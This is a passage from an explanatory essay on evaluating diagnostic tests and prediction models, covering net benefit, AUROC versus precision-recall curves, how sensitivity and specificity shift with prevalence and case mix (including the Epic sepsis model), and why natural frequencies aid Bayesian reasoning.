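The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. In the blood marker example, a high result multiplies the odds by 25 in both the original group and the general practice. The doctor's belief should also depend on the pre-test probability, so the probability after a high result is 89% in the original group and 57% in the practice. The PPV is this probability when the doctor knows nothing about the patient except the result. Whether she should operate depends on the decision threshold too. If the patient's probability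 is 57%, she should operate if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 70%.

Sensitivity alone is not enough to answer any of these questions, because the evidence also depends on how often the result occurs in people without the condition. The 2014 post disputes Royall's view that likelihood ratios measure evidence in general. That dispute matters less here, because a doctor compares two hypotheses fixed in advance, and studies can measure how often each result occurs under each one.

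### Net benefit

A study of many patients can answer the question about action by counting the good and bad results of a policy on one scale. *Net benefit* does this in units of true positives. At a decision threshold *t*, the definition is:

net benefit = (true positives / *N*) − (false positives / *N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

*N* is the number of people examined. At ADNEX's usual threshold of 10%, each false positive cancels one-ninth of a true positive:

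net benefit = 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.44

This has to be compared with what doctors could achieve without the model. If they operated on all 894 women as if their tumours were malignant, they would have 434 true positives and 460 false positives, and the net benefit would be 0.43. If they treated nobody as having a malignant tumour, the net benefit would be zero.

The difference between 0.44 and 0.43 looks trivial partly because of the unit. Using ADNEX spares 296 women with benign tumours the extensive operation but misses 20 malignant tumours. If one missed malignant tumour counts as much as nine needless extensive operations, the 20 misses offset the gain from sparing 180 of these women. The gain from sparing the other 116 is equivalent to sparing 13 out of every 100 women a needless extensive operation without missing any malignant tumours.

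The model is more useful where prevalence is lower. Among the 587 women at the Danish general hospitals and practices, the 10% cut-off gave 32 true positives and 89 false positives. If 10% is also the right threshold for a referral, the model's net benefit is 0.038. Referring everyone would have a net benefit of −0.028, which is worse than the zero from referring nobody.

Net benefit is closely related to the predictive values. Rearranging the formula gives:

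net benefit = share flagged × (PPV − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

A model therefore does better than treating nobody whenever its PPV is above the threshold, and better than treating everybody whenever the risk after a negative result is below the threshold. For ADNEX at a 10% threshold, the PPV is 72% and the risk after a negative result is 6%, so the predictive values are enough to show that the model is better than either policy. Net benefit also measures how much better it is, and can compare two models when one has the higher PPV and the other the higher NPV.

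The result depends on a threshold that doctors may disagree about. Researchers therefore plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, in a graph called a *decision curve*. Across the range that clinicians considered reasonable, the ADNEX model had a higher net benefit than treating everybody or nobody.

### Why a better model can have worse accuracy

Van Calster and colleagues call a measure *proper* if, on average, no model can score better on it than a model with the correct probabilities. Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV are improper, as are accuracy (the share of all cases classified correctly) and other summaries of the two-by-two table. A few of these summaries are proper at certain thresholds, such as accuracy at 50%, but doctors seldom need those thresholds.

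A developer can raise sensitivity to 100% by inflating every probability until everyone is above the cut-off. Deflating the probabilities raises specificity, and usually PPV as well, because only the most obvious cases remain above the cut-off. Reporting both measures in a pair reveals this, because one normally gets worse as the other improves, but it does not show whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

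The corrected version of ADNEX flagged 13 more malignant tumours and 105 more benign ones than the original. Accuracy fell from 79% to 69% because it counts both kinds of error equally. If one true positive offsets nine false positives, the 105 extra false positives cancel about 12 of the 13 extra true positives, so the corrected model was slightly better, and its net benefit rose from 0.443 to 0.444.

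Van Calster and colleagues also simulated 2,000 data sets in which they knew each person's true probability. With a threshold of 10%, the true probabilities classified only 41% of people correctly. A distorted model, which moved probabilities below 50% towards zero and the others towards 100%, classified 74% correctly. But its net benefit was 0.10, compared with 0.23 for the true probabilities, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have led to much worse decisions.

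Net benefit can also miss serious faults. Another distorted model in the simulation gave a person with a true risk of 20% an estimate of 92%. Its net benefit matched that of the true probabilities because both numbers are above the 10% threshold and so lead to the same action. But a patient told 92% would have been badly misinformed, and a doctor with a 50% threshold would have wrongly treated him. Van Calster and colleagues therefore want researchers to check calibration separately.

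The objection to improper measures matters most when someone uses them to build or choose a model. A laboratory that describes a finished test by its sensitivity and specificity is not trying to maximise either one. Van Calster and colleagues accept this descriptive use of either pair, provided that researchers report both members and add them to a core set of other results.

The core set consists of the area under the ROC curve, a plot of predicted against observed risks, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the probabilities given to people with and without the condition. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, recommends the same set.

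### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

The first item in the core set, the area under the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, is the most disputed. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person without it. It is 0.5 for a useless model, 1 for one that ranks everybody correctly, and 0.91 for ADNEX.

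Both axes of the ROC curve condition on the outcome, so the AUROC does not depend directly on prevalence. Many machine-learning researchers see this as a defect when the condition is rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) and *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) both explain that the false positive rate divides by the number of actual negatives, so it can stay low even when there are many false positives. The usual alternative is the *precision-recall curve*, which plots PPV against sensitivity, and the area under it, the AUPRC.

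When positive cases are rare, a large improvement in PPV can barely change the AUROC. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on detecting rare cases, uses a data set in which 0.17% of credit card transactions are fraudulent. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the fraud with a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 transactions, it flags 153 fraudulent ones and 998 honest ones, so its PPV is 13%. If engineers cut the false positive rate to 0.1%, the PPV rises to about 60%. But the detector's point on the ROC curve moves by less than one percentage point, and if the rest of the curve stays the same, the AUROC rises by less than 0.01. *VAE-Inf* cites Saito and Rehmsmeier's 2015 paper to support the view that the AUPRC is more informative in such cases.

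Van Calster and colleagues reply that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", since it measures how well a model ranks people and nobody should expect it to measure usefulness too. They advise against the AUPRC because it has no clear interpretation, changes with prevalence and ignores true negatives. In medicine, true negatives are often people who avoid a needless operation because of the test.

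McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, analysed how the AUROC and AUPRC respond to a model's mistakes and concluded that the AUPRC is not generally better for rare conditions. For example, a model might rank ten transactions by suspicion and place the two fraudulent ones second and sixth. Moving either of them up one place raises the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75. The AUPRC, calculated in the usual way as average precision, rises from 0.42 to 0.67 if the second-placed transaction moves up, but only to 0.45 if the sixth-placed one does.

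Giving extra weight to the highest-ranked cases makes sense for a bank whose investigators can check only a few transactions a day, but less sense for a hospital that must decide about every patient. McDermott and colleagues add that the AUPRC can unduly favour improvements for groups in which the condition is more common, which could widen disparities between groups.

Critics of the AUROC are right, though, that it can hide an important improvement. If investigating a transaction is worthwhile above a 10% chance of fraud, cutting the false positive rate raises the net benefit from 42 to 142 true positives per 100,000 transactions. But this supports reporting net benefit, which shows the improvement directly, more than it supports replacing one area with another, because neither area depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

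Some researchers report measures from both pairs. *BiPETE* (2025) presents a model that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from health records. It reports both areas, and it also gives PPV, sensitivity and specificity at three cut-offs to make the results easier to interpret.

### When there is only a yes or a no

Defenders of the simple pairs can point out that many tests have no underlying score to recover. A rapid test may show only a line or no line, and many decision rules indicate only whether to order a scan. Such a test has just two likelihood ratios. A regression model can still combine the result with the patient's age and symptoms, but it cannot distinguish a strong positive from a weak one.

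Counts are also easy to check. *Binary diagnostic tests* reports mammography results for 122,355 women aged 50 to 64 in the British Million Women Study. The results included 629 true positives, 3,885 false positives, 97 false negatives and 117,744 true negatives. Anyone can confirm from these numbers that the PPV was 13.9% and the sensitivity 86.6%.

Readers can use the same counts to apply their own view of the harms. If they would accept 19 needless follow-up examinations for each cancer found, the net benefit is 3.5 true positives per 1,000 women. If they would accept only four, the net benefit is negative, because the PPV is below the corresponding threshold of 20%. Checking an AUROC or a calibration plot, by contrast, requires every patient's estimate and outcome, which Van Calster and colleagues published for the 894 women.

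Supporters of regression also accept simple rules. Moons and Grobbee suggest turning a model into a decision rule that is easy to apply where doctors need one, and Bossuyt makes a similar proposal. Once a model becomes a rule for whether to scan, its results fit into a two-by-two table again. Researchers can then report its sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, and use the same four counts to calculate whether following the rule does more good than scanning everybody or nobody.

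## Do sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes?

A doctor can safely apply a published sensitivity and specificity to her own patients only if the two rates are about the same for them as for the patients studied. With ADNEX at the 10% cut-off, sensitivity was 95% and specificity 64% among the 894 women, but 73% and 84% at the Danish general hospitals and practices, where malignant tumours were much rarer. The case for treating the two rates as properties of a test depends on how common and how large such differences are.

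### What the definition guarantees

By definition, sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the proportion of tested people who have the condition. But a sensitivity measured in one hospital may not hold in another if the people with the condition differ in any way that affects the test.

Teaching materials often blur this distinction. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes both rates as "inherently stable measures of test performance" and mentions only in parentheses that they can vary with the population. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting accuracy studies, consider it "well established" that the rates are not fixed. Rutjes, Binney and colleagues, in *Should we believe the legend of fixed sensitivity*, call the belief that they are fixed a widespread myth and plan short videos and a review of textbooks to correct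 it.

Few experts, however, claim that sensitivity and specificity are completely constant. Even the McMaster group, which called them "stable properties", warned about the mix of patients. The practical disagreement is about how much they vary and whether a doctor can safely ignore it.

### A different mix of cases

Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced cases of a disease and 60% of early ones. In a clinic where 80% of cases are advanced, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%, or 88%. In a clinic where 20% are advanced, it is 67%. The test's detection rate for each stage is the same in both clinics, and the calculation does not involve prevalence. But clinics where a larger share of cases are advanced often have higher prevalence too, so sensitivity and prevalence tend to rise together.

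This variation is called the *spectrum effect*. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces its first description to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned in 1978 that a study with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test performs in practice. Many writers call it "spectrum bias", but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "effect" because the test really does perform differently in different groups, so the variation need not be a mistake by the researchers.

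Specificity also depends on which people without the condition are tested. Doctors measure the hormone BNP to find out whether heart failure is making a patient breathless. One widely publicised study reported a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 76%, but the treating doctors were already fairly sure of the diagnosis in about three-quarters of its patients. Among patients whose diagnosis was uncertain, several studies found a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 55%. Doctors most need the test for these patients, and it wrongly flagged 45% of those without heart failure, compared with 24% in the first study.

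Correcting for prevalence does not solve this problem. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, 10% of whom have a bacterial infection. A case-control study compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. From those rates, the doctor would calculate a PPV of 78%. A study in the general population found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a PPV of 50%. Both calculations use the right prevalence, but only the second uses error rates from people like the doctor's patients.

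### Conditions with a dividing line

Many conditions are matters of degree. Diabetes, for example, is diagnosed above a chosen level of blood sugar. In 1997, Brenner and Gefeller modelled such a condition as a continuous trait divided at a cutoff, with a test that measures the trait imperfectly. The test is most likely to misclassify people near the cutoff, so its error rates depend on how many people are near it.

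The following invented figures show how this works. The test treats people with the same true blood sugar identically in both places.

| True blood sugar | Share the test flags | People in a community | People in a clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Well below the limit** | 1% | 800 | 300 |
| **Just below** | 30% | 150 | 200 |
| **Just above** | 70% | 40 | 200 |
| **Well above** | 99% | 10 | 300 |

In the community, 50 of the 1,000 people have diabetes and the test flags about 38 of them, a sensitivity of 76%. It also flags 53 of the 950 others, so its specificity is 94%. In the clinic, half of the people have diabetes, and sensitivity and specificity are both 87%. Most diabetics in the community are only just over the limit, so the test misses them more easily. The clinic's healthy patients are more often just under the limit, so the test is more likely to flag them by mistake.

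A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 14 in the community and 7 in the clinic. A community doctor who used the clinic's rates with her own prevalence of 5% would calculate a PPV of 27% instead of the correct 42%.

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated the same process by moving a bell-shaped distribution past a fixed dividing line, and likelihood ratios changed by as much as tenfold. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Brenner and Gefeller found sensitivity could depend on prevalence about as strongly as PPV does.

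The model does not apply to conditions that are either present or absent, such as pregnancy, but a test for such a condition can still perform differently in different settings. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that a pregnancy test would appear more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where pregnant women are well past the earliest stage, than in the wider community.

### Referral and expectation

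Doctors change the mix of patients when they decide whom to refer. Suppose that, among people without the disease, a scan gives a false positive in half of those who have a harmless inflammation and in none of the others. If 10% of people without the disease have the inflammation, the scan's specificity is 95%. But the inflammation also causes pain, and family doctors send patients in pain to hospital. If 60% of the people without the disease whom they refer have the inflammation, the scan's specificity at the hospital is 70%. Prevalence is also higher at the hospital, because the disease causes pain too.

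Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig call this a referral filter in *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*. They also note that prevalence itself can change the error rates, because people who interpret scans may judge them differently when they expect more disease. *Hip fracture or not* describes an experiment in which medical practitioners looked for hip fractures at different prevalences. When fractures were rare, experts became more reluctant to report one, which lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, while novices became more willing to report one. The test's error rates therefore depend on the person interpreting the X-ray as well as on the physics of the X-ray.

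### Mistakes in the reference standard

Sensitivity can also appear to change when the test and the patients have not, because the reference standard misclassifies some patients. Suppose a test has a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the reference standard has 95% for both, and their errors are independent.

If 500 of 10,000 people have the condition, the reference standard correctly identifies 475 of them and wrongly labels 475 healthy people as ill. Researchers calculate sensitivity from all 950. The test flags about 428 of the 475 who are ill and 48 of the 475 who are healthy, so its apparent sensitivity is 50%. If 5,000 of the 10,000 have the condition, healthy people make up a much smaller share of those labelled ill, and apparent sensitivity is 86%. Apparent specificity falls slightly, from 90% to 86%.

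Other features of a study can have a similar effect. Leeflang and colleagues mention verification bias and the exclusion of patients who are difficult to classify. Excluding these patients makes a test look more accurate and may also change prevalence. A difference between two published sensitivities therefore does not by itself show that the test worked better in one place.

### What the studies found

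Some of the best early evidence comes from exercise ECGs, because doctors can check the results by examining the coronary arteries directly. Hlatky, Pryor and colleagues analysed 1,401 patients with coronary disease and 868 without it in *Factors affecting sensitivity and specificity of exercise electrocardiography* (1984). Sensitivity depended on the number of diseased arteries, the type of chest pain, age, sex and the highest heart rate during exercise. Only the heart rate had a significant independent effect on specificity.

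Moons and colleagues found large differences in a smaller group of 295 patients (*Limitations of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratio, and bayes' theorem*, 1997). Sensitivity was 64% in men and 30% in women, and it ranged from 39% to 77% depending on how many arteries were diseased. The likelihood ratio of a positive result ranged from 3.8 to 17.0 across subgroups. A positive result would raise a 40% chance of disease to 72% with the lowest ratio and 92% with the highest.

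Both studies compared patients within one group, so the variation did not come from different laboratories or definitions. But small subgroups can exaggerate differences. Moons and colleagues had only 88 patients without disease, and specificity was higher in women (97%) than in men (89%). In the McMaster group's ECG example, specificity was lower in women. Doctors should not assume that either difference will recur among their own patients.

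In 2013, Leeflang and colleagues reanalysed 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies of many different tests, to see how often sensitivity and specificity varied with prevalence among studies of the same test. They found a significant effect on at least one of the two in 8 of the 23. At higher prevalence, specificity was lower in all eight and sensitivity was significantly higher in two. The lack of a significant effect in the other 15 is weak evidence of stability, because each meta-analysis contained only 10 to 39 studies.

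The differences were sometimes large enough to affect treatment. Across studies of CT scans for blood clots in the lung, as prevalence rose from 25% to 82%, the fitted sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and the fitted specificity fell from 97% to 58%. If 30% of a doctor's patients have a clot, the likelihood ratio estimated for that prevalence gives a PPV of 89%. The ratio from a study with 57% prevalence would give 73%.

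Murad and colleagues then examined 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. They left out case-control studies and divided the rest into four groups by prevalence within each meta-analysis, to compare studies of the same kind of test. In the group with the highest prevalence, the odds of detecting a case were 1.47 times those in the group with the lowest (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.58), and the odds of correctly clearing a person without the condition were 0.47 times as high (0.44 to 0.51).

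With these odds ratios, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at the lowest prevalences would have a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 81% at the highest. The false positive rate would nearly double, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result would fall from 8 to 4.5.

If prevalence rose from 15% to 40% over the same range, PPV would rise from 59% to 75%. A doctor who assumed constant error rates would correctly expect a much higher PPV, but her estimate of 84% would be nine percentage points too high. For a typical test, then, calculating PPV from borrowed error rates and the new prevalence is better than borrowing the PPV itself, although the error can still be substantial.

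### Why the correlation is hard to interpret

These analyses do not establish that higher prevalence caused the change in error rates. A specialist hospital may have more disease, sicker patients and a different reference standard, and each can alter sensitivity. Only 14 of the 92 reviews that Murad and colleagues used discussed the spectrum effect as a possible influence on accuracy, so most gave little help in separating these explanations.

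Differing cut-offs are another explanation. If researchers in places with more disease also used lower cut-offs, sensitivity would be higher and specificity lower there even if the patients were alike. Even without a numerical cut-off, radiologists can differ in how suspicious a shadow must look before they report it. Murad and colleagues acknowledge that differing cut-offs may have contributed to their result.

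Cut-offs probably do not explain all of the change. In the simplest model, lowering a cut-off raises the odds that a case tests positive and lowers the odds that a healthy person tests negative by the same factor. The actual factors were 1.47 and about 2.1, so specificity fell by more than this model predicts. But the model assumes a symmetrical ROC curve, and an asymmetrical curve could produce unequal factors without any change in the patients.

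The ADNEX formula gives a higher probability of malignancy to a woman at a specialised cancer centre than to a woman elsewhere with the same age, blood result and scan. A 10% cut-off therefore flags tumours that look less suspicious at such a centre, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Malignant tumours may also be easier to recognise there. We cannot tell from the counts at one cut-off how much each explanation contributes to the differences between centres.

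An average over thousands of studies is also a poor guide to one particular test, because some tests may have nearly constant error rates while others vary widely. A doctor needs a reason to expect one or the other, which the causal relation between the condition and the findings can provide.

### Whether the findings are effects or causes

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, distinguish between predicting an effect from its cause and predicting a cause from its effect. A program that reads handwritten digits predicts a cause from its effect, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the marks on the page. If people start writing more 7s, the way they write a 7 has no reason to change. Schölkopf and colleagues assume more generally that how a cause produces its effect does not depend on how common the cause is.

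In diagnosis, the outcome often causes the findings used to predict it, because diseases cause symptoms. If a disease becomes more common but produces the same findings in the people who have it, a test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Machine-learning researchers call this *label shift*, since only the frequency of the outcomes (the labels) has changed.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a model trained in August to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays. In August, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia and the model flags about 0.1%. In January it flags 5%. If the only change is that more people have pneumonia, the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, and researchers can use them to estimate the new prevalence without knowing which January patients have the disease.

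Suppose the model detects 80% of cases. Since it flags only 0.1% of patients in August, its false positive rate must be about 0.02%. The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a January prevalence of (0.05 − 0.0002)/(0.8 − 0.0002), or 6.2%. Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of outcomes and use the result to retrain the model.

The probabilities for individual patients need to change with prevalence. The odds of pneumonia before the X-ray are about 66 times as high in January as in August, so the same X-ray result that means a 2% chance of pneumonia in August means a 58% chance in January. A doctor who kept using the August probabilities in January would miss many patients who needed treatment.

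Prognosis usually works in the other direction, from causes to outcome. Age and diabetes help cause heart attacks, and doctors use them to predict who will have one. If another clinic has older patients but a person of a given age and health has the same risk in both places, the individual probabilities estimated at the first clinic also apply at the second. Researchers call this *covariate shift* because the frequency of the findings, or covariates, has changed.

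In the following invented example, a heart attack model is correct about every risk, and doctors flag anyone with a ten-year risk of 20% or more:

| Ten-year risk | People in a general practice | People in a diabetes clinic |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 700 | 300 |
| **20%** | 200 | 300 |
| **50%** | 100 | 400 |

The practice can expect 125 heart attacks, 90 of them among the 300 people flagged, so sensitivity is 72% and PPV is 30%. The clinic can expect 275, with 260 among the 700 people flagged, so sensitivity is 95% and PPV is 37%. Specificity falls from 76% to 39%, even though the model is equally accurate about each person in both places. The NPV stays at 95% only because everyone below the cut-off has the same risk. If the unflagged group included some people at 2% risk and others at 10%, the NPV could change too.

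van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, applies this distinction to medical models. He defines a change in case mix as a change in the frequency of whichever variable is the cause. In diagnosis, sensitivity, specificity and the area under the ROC curve should then hold steady while calibration changes. In prognosis, a model with the right probabilities should stay calibrated while the other measures change.

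He tested part of this on published models of cardiovascular disease, comparing each model's AUROC in the original study with its AUROC in later studies. The relative change varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as he had predicted. But only 16 of the 1,170 later studies concerned diagnostic models, and he could not test with these data whether prognostic models stayed better calibrated. The result supports the theory but does not show how much a doctor can rely on it.

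The main difficulty is that many models use both causes and effects. ADNEX combines age, which affects the risk of cancer, with ultrasound features, which the tumour produces. A change in patients' ages would affect the model differently from a change in the frequency of tumours, and both may happen at once. Van Amsterdam suggests that developers who need stable performance use only causes or only effects where they can.

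Even when all the findings are effects of the disease, label shift requires the mix of cases to stay the same. It fails in the example of early and advanced disease because "having the disease" covers two stages that affect the test differently. It could still hold within each stage. Sensitivities of 95% for advanced cases and 60% for early ones might carry over to another clinic even when the overall sensitivity does not, and a doctor who knew her own mix of stages could use them to calculate the overall sensitivity for her patients.

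### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by a severe infection. Epic, a company whose software stores patients' records, sells a model that repeatedly estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 1 was a regression model with fixed weights, so every hospital used the same formula.

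Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a cut-off of 6, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies with a total of 922,754 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Chance accounted for almost none of the variation between the three studies' results.

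Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested version 1 in two county emergency departments, also at a cut-off of 6. An alert appeared at some point in 41% of encounters with sepsis. When they counted only a six-hour window around sepsis onset, sensitivity was 14.7%, specificity 95.3% and PPV 7.6%. The median alert came at onset.

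Differences in prevalence and severity cannot fully explain results like these, because the studies also counted alerts differently. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* explains that many researchers use only a patient's highest score. The Michigan hospital's system calculated a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stayed longer had more chances to cross the cut-off. When only the highest score counts, longer stays can raise sensitivity and lower specificity even if each score is just as accurate.

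The findings the model used also depended partly on what doctors had already done. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an evaluation of 77,000 hospitalised adults in which the model appeared accurate when it made predictions after patients had received tests or treatments for sepsis. By then, clinicians already suspected the condition. A doctor's decision to order a blood test is neither a cause nor a direct effect of sepsis, and hospitals differ in how readily their doctors order one, so there is little reason to expect either the error rates or the individual probabilities to carry over from one hospital to another.

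Epic released version 2 in November 2022 and trains it on local data, so hospitals no longer share one set of weights. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems, much better than most results for version 1. But performance still varied considerably between institutions, PPV was low, and the model produced many alerts. The researchers recommend that each institution test the model on its own patients.

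### How to settle the question for one test

Researchers could find out how much a particular test's sensitivity and specificity vary by measuring them in several places with different prevalences, such as general practices, ordinary hospitals and a specialist centre. They would need to recruit patients consecutively, use the same cut-off everywhere and give everyone the same reference standard, applied by people who don't know the test result.

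To explain a difference, the researchers would also need to record how severe each case was and what was wrong with the patients who did not have the condition. Bossuyt and colleagues include both in their checklist. If sensitivity differed between the hospitals overall but was the same among patients at the same stage, the mix of stages would explain the difference. If the researchers kept the full measurements, not just the positive and negative results, they could check whether a different cut-off removed the difference. For scans, they could also isolate the effect of expectation by showing the same readers the same images twice, once among many other cases of disease and once among few.

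Similar sensitivity and specificity in every place would be convincing evidence of stability only if the patients differed between places. Van Amsterdam points out that if a diagnostic model's calibration also stays the same, the patients were probably too alike to test this. The evidence would be stronger if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same while calibration changed.

Such a study would need about 900 people with the condition in each place to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 80% in one and 85% in the other. Where prevalence is 5%, finding that many means testing about 18,000 people. The median study in the analysis by Murad and colleagues had 157 people.

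## Which numbers do people reason with correctly?

Even if a test's sensitivity and specificity are the same everywhere, a doctor reading a result still has to turn them into a probability of disease. Since the 1970s, psychologists and doctors have run experiments to measure how many people can do this. Most people fail when given percentages, and more succeed when given counts of people.

People often mistake the probability of the result given the condition for the probability of the condition given the result, as when they read a sensitivity as a PPV. Statisticians call this the error of the transposed conditional, and psychologists call it the inverse fallacy.

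### The same question in 1978 and 2014

In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it that has a false positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely a person with a positive result is to have the disease, if you know nothing about the person's symptoms.

Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 of the other 999 test positive. If the test detects the one case, about one in 51 positive results is correct, or 2%. Only 11 of the 60 (18%) gave this answer. The most common answer, given by 27, was 95%. They had apparently read "5% of healthy people test positive" as "5% of people who test positive are healthy".

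The question did not give the test's sensitivity. But a sensitivity below 100% would only lower the PPV, so the omission does not justify an answer of 95%.

Manrai and colleagues asked 61 doctors and students at a Boston-area hospital the same question and published the results in 2014. This time 14 (23%) were right, and 27 again said 95%. The small improvement could easily be due to chance.

Other studies have found much the same. Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015), in *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, reviewed 24 of them. In the 13 studies that gave health professionals the prevalence and the error rates, the share who calculated the right probability of disease ranged from 0% to 61%. They usually overestimated it after a positive result. In one study, 56% gave a higher probability after a negative result than before it, although it should have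 been lower.

Doctors can know the definitions and still reason incorrectly. In four of the studies, between 76% and 88% of doctors picked the correct definition of sensitivity. In one study that also asked about PPV, 76% could define sensitivity and 61% could define PPV. Doctors are therefore more familiar with sensitivity than with PPV, the measure they need to interpret a positive result. Even the 76% may overstate their understanding. In another study, 13 general practitioners said they understood the terms, but only one could explain any of them in an interview.

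Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems in percentages to 30 doctors and 56 students of psychology and medicine, and also measured their confidence in each answer. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of participants answered wrongly. When the researchers weighted each answer by the person's confidence, wrong answers outweighed right ones among both doctors and students. The doctors did not score significantly better than the students. Specialists and senior doctors did better than junior doctors, but the two groups had only 19 and 11 members.

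### The mammography problem in percentages and in counts

The physician David Eddy described the best-known problem of this kind in 1982. In the version that later researchers used, 1% of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive in 80% of women with cancer and in 9.6% of women without it. The task is to find the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer.

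By Bayes' theorem, it is

(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) = 0.008/0.103 = 7.8%

Eddy reported that about 95 of 100 doctors, in an informal sample, put the probability between 70% and 80%.

The same calculation is easier with counts of people. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 have a positive mammogram. 95 of the other 990 women also have a positive mammogram. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

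Counts like these are called *natural frequencies*. They come from splitting a whole group of people first by outcome and then by test result. The proportion of people with the outcome has to be the same as in the population, so counts from a case-control study would not give the right answer.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested whether natural frequencies help. They paid 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, to solve 15 problems, including this one. Each problem came in four versions, and each student solved two of the versions, a week apart. An answer counted only if it was right to the nearest percentage point and the student's written working showed sound reasoning.

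| Version | Information in the mammography problem | Correct answers, all 15 problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentages, three figures** | 1% have cancer; 80% of them test positive; 9.6% of the others test positive | 16% |
| **Percentages, two figures** | 10.3% test positive; 0.8% have cancer and test positive | 28% |
| **Counts, three figures** | 10 of 1,000 have cancer; 8 of the 10 test positive; 95 of the other 990 test positive | 46% |
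| **Counts, two figures** | 103 of 1,000 test positive; 8 of 1,000 have cancer and test positive | 50% |

The students' working also showed that their most common mistake was to multiply the prevalence by the sensitivity and stop, which leaves out the false positives and gives 0.8% in the mammography problem. The next most common was to give the sensitivity as the answer, which is the transposed conditional. Others subtracted the false positive rate from the sensitivity, which gives 70.4%. Both the sensitivity and this figure are within the range that Eddy's doctors chose, so we can't tell from the doctors' answers alone which mistake they made.

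Later studies confirmed that counts help. Medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* solved 7% of problems with percentages and 45% with natural frequencies. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles, McDowell and Jacobs found average success rates of 4% with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies (reported in Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018, *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*). Even with counts, about three-quarters of people still get the problem wrong.

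### Why counts help

Psychologists have two main explanations. Supporters of the *ecological rationality* account argue that human minds evolved to learn from events one at a time, as they happen. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 patients. When someone arrives with a certain symptom, she needs to remember only how many earlier patients with that symptom had the disease (8) and how many did not (95). She doesn't have to consider prevalence separately, because both counts already reflect it. Percentages are a recent invention, and they separate the error rates from the prevalence, so the reader has to combine them again.

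Supporters of the *nested-sets* account think counts help because they make it obvious which group is part of which. The 8 women with cancer and a positive result are plainly among the 103 women who tested positive. If this account is right, people should also reason correctly with percentages, as long as the problem makes the groups clear.

The Salzburg results give some support to each account. Two percentages that refer directly to the women who test positive produced more correct answers than the usual three percentages, so arrangement matters. But both versions with counts produced more correct answers still. Counts also make the arithmetic simpler, which could explain much of the difference without appealing to evolution.

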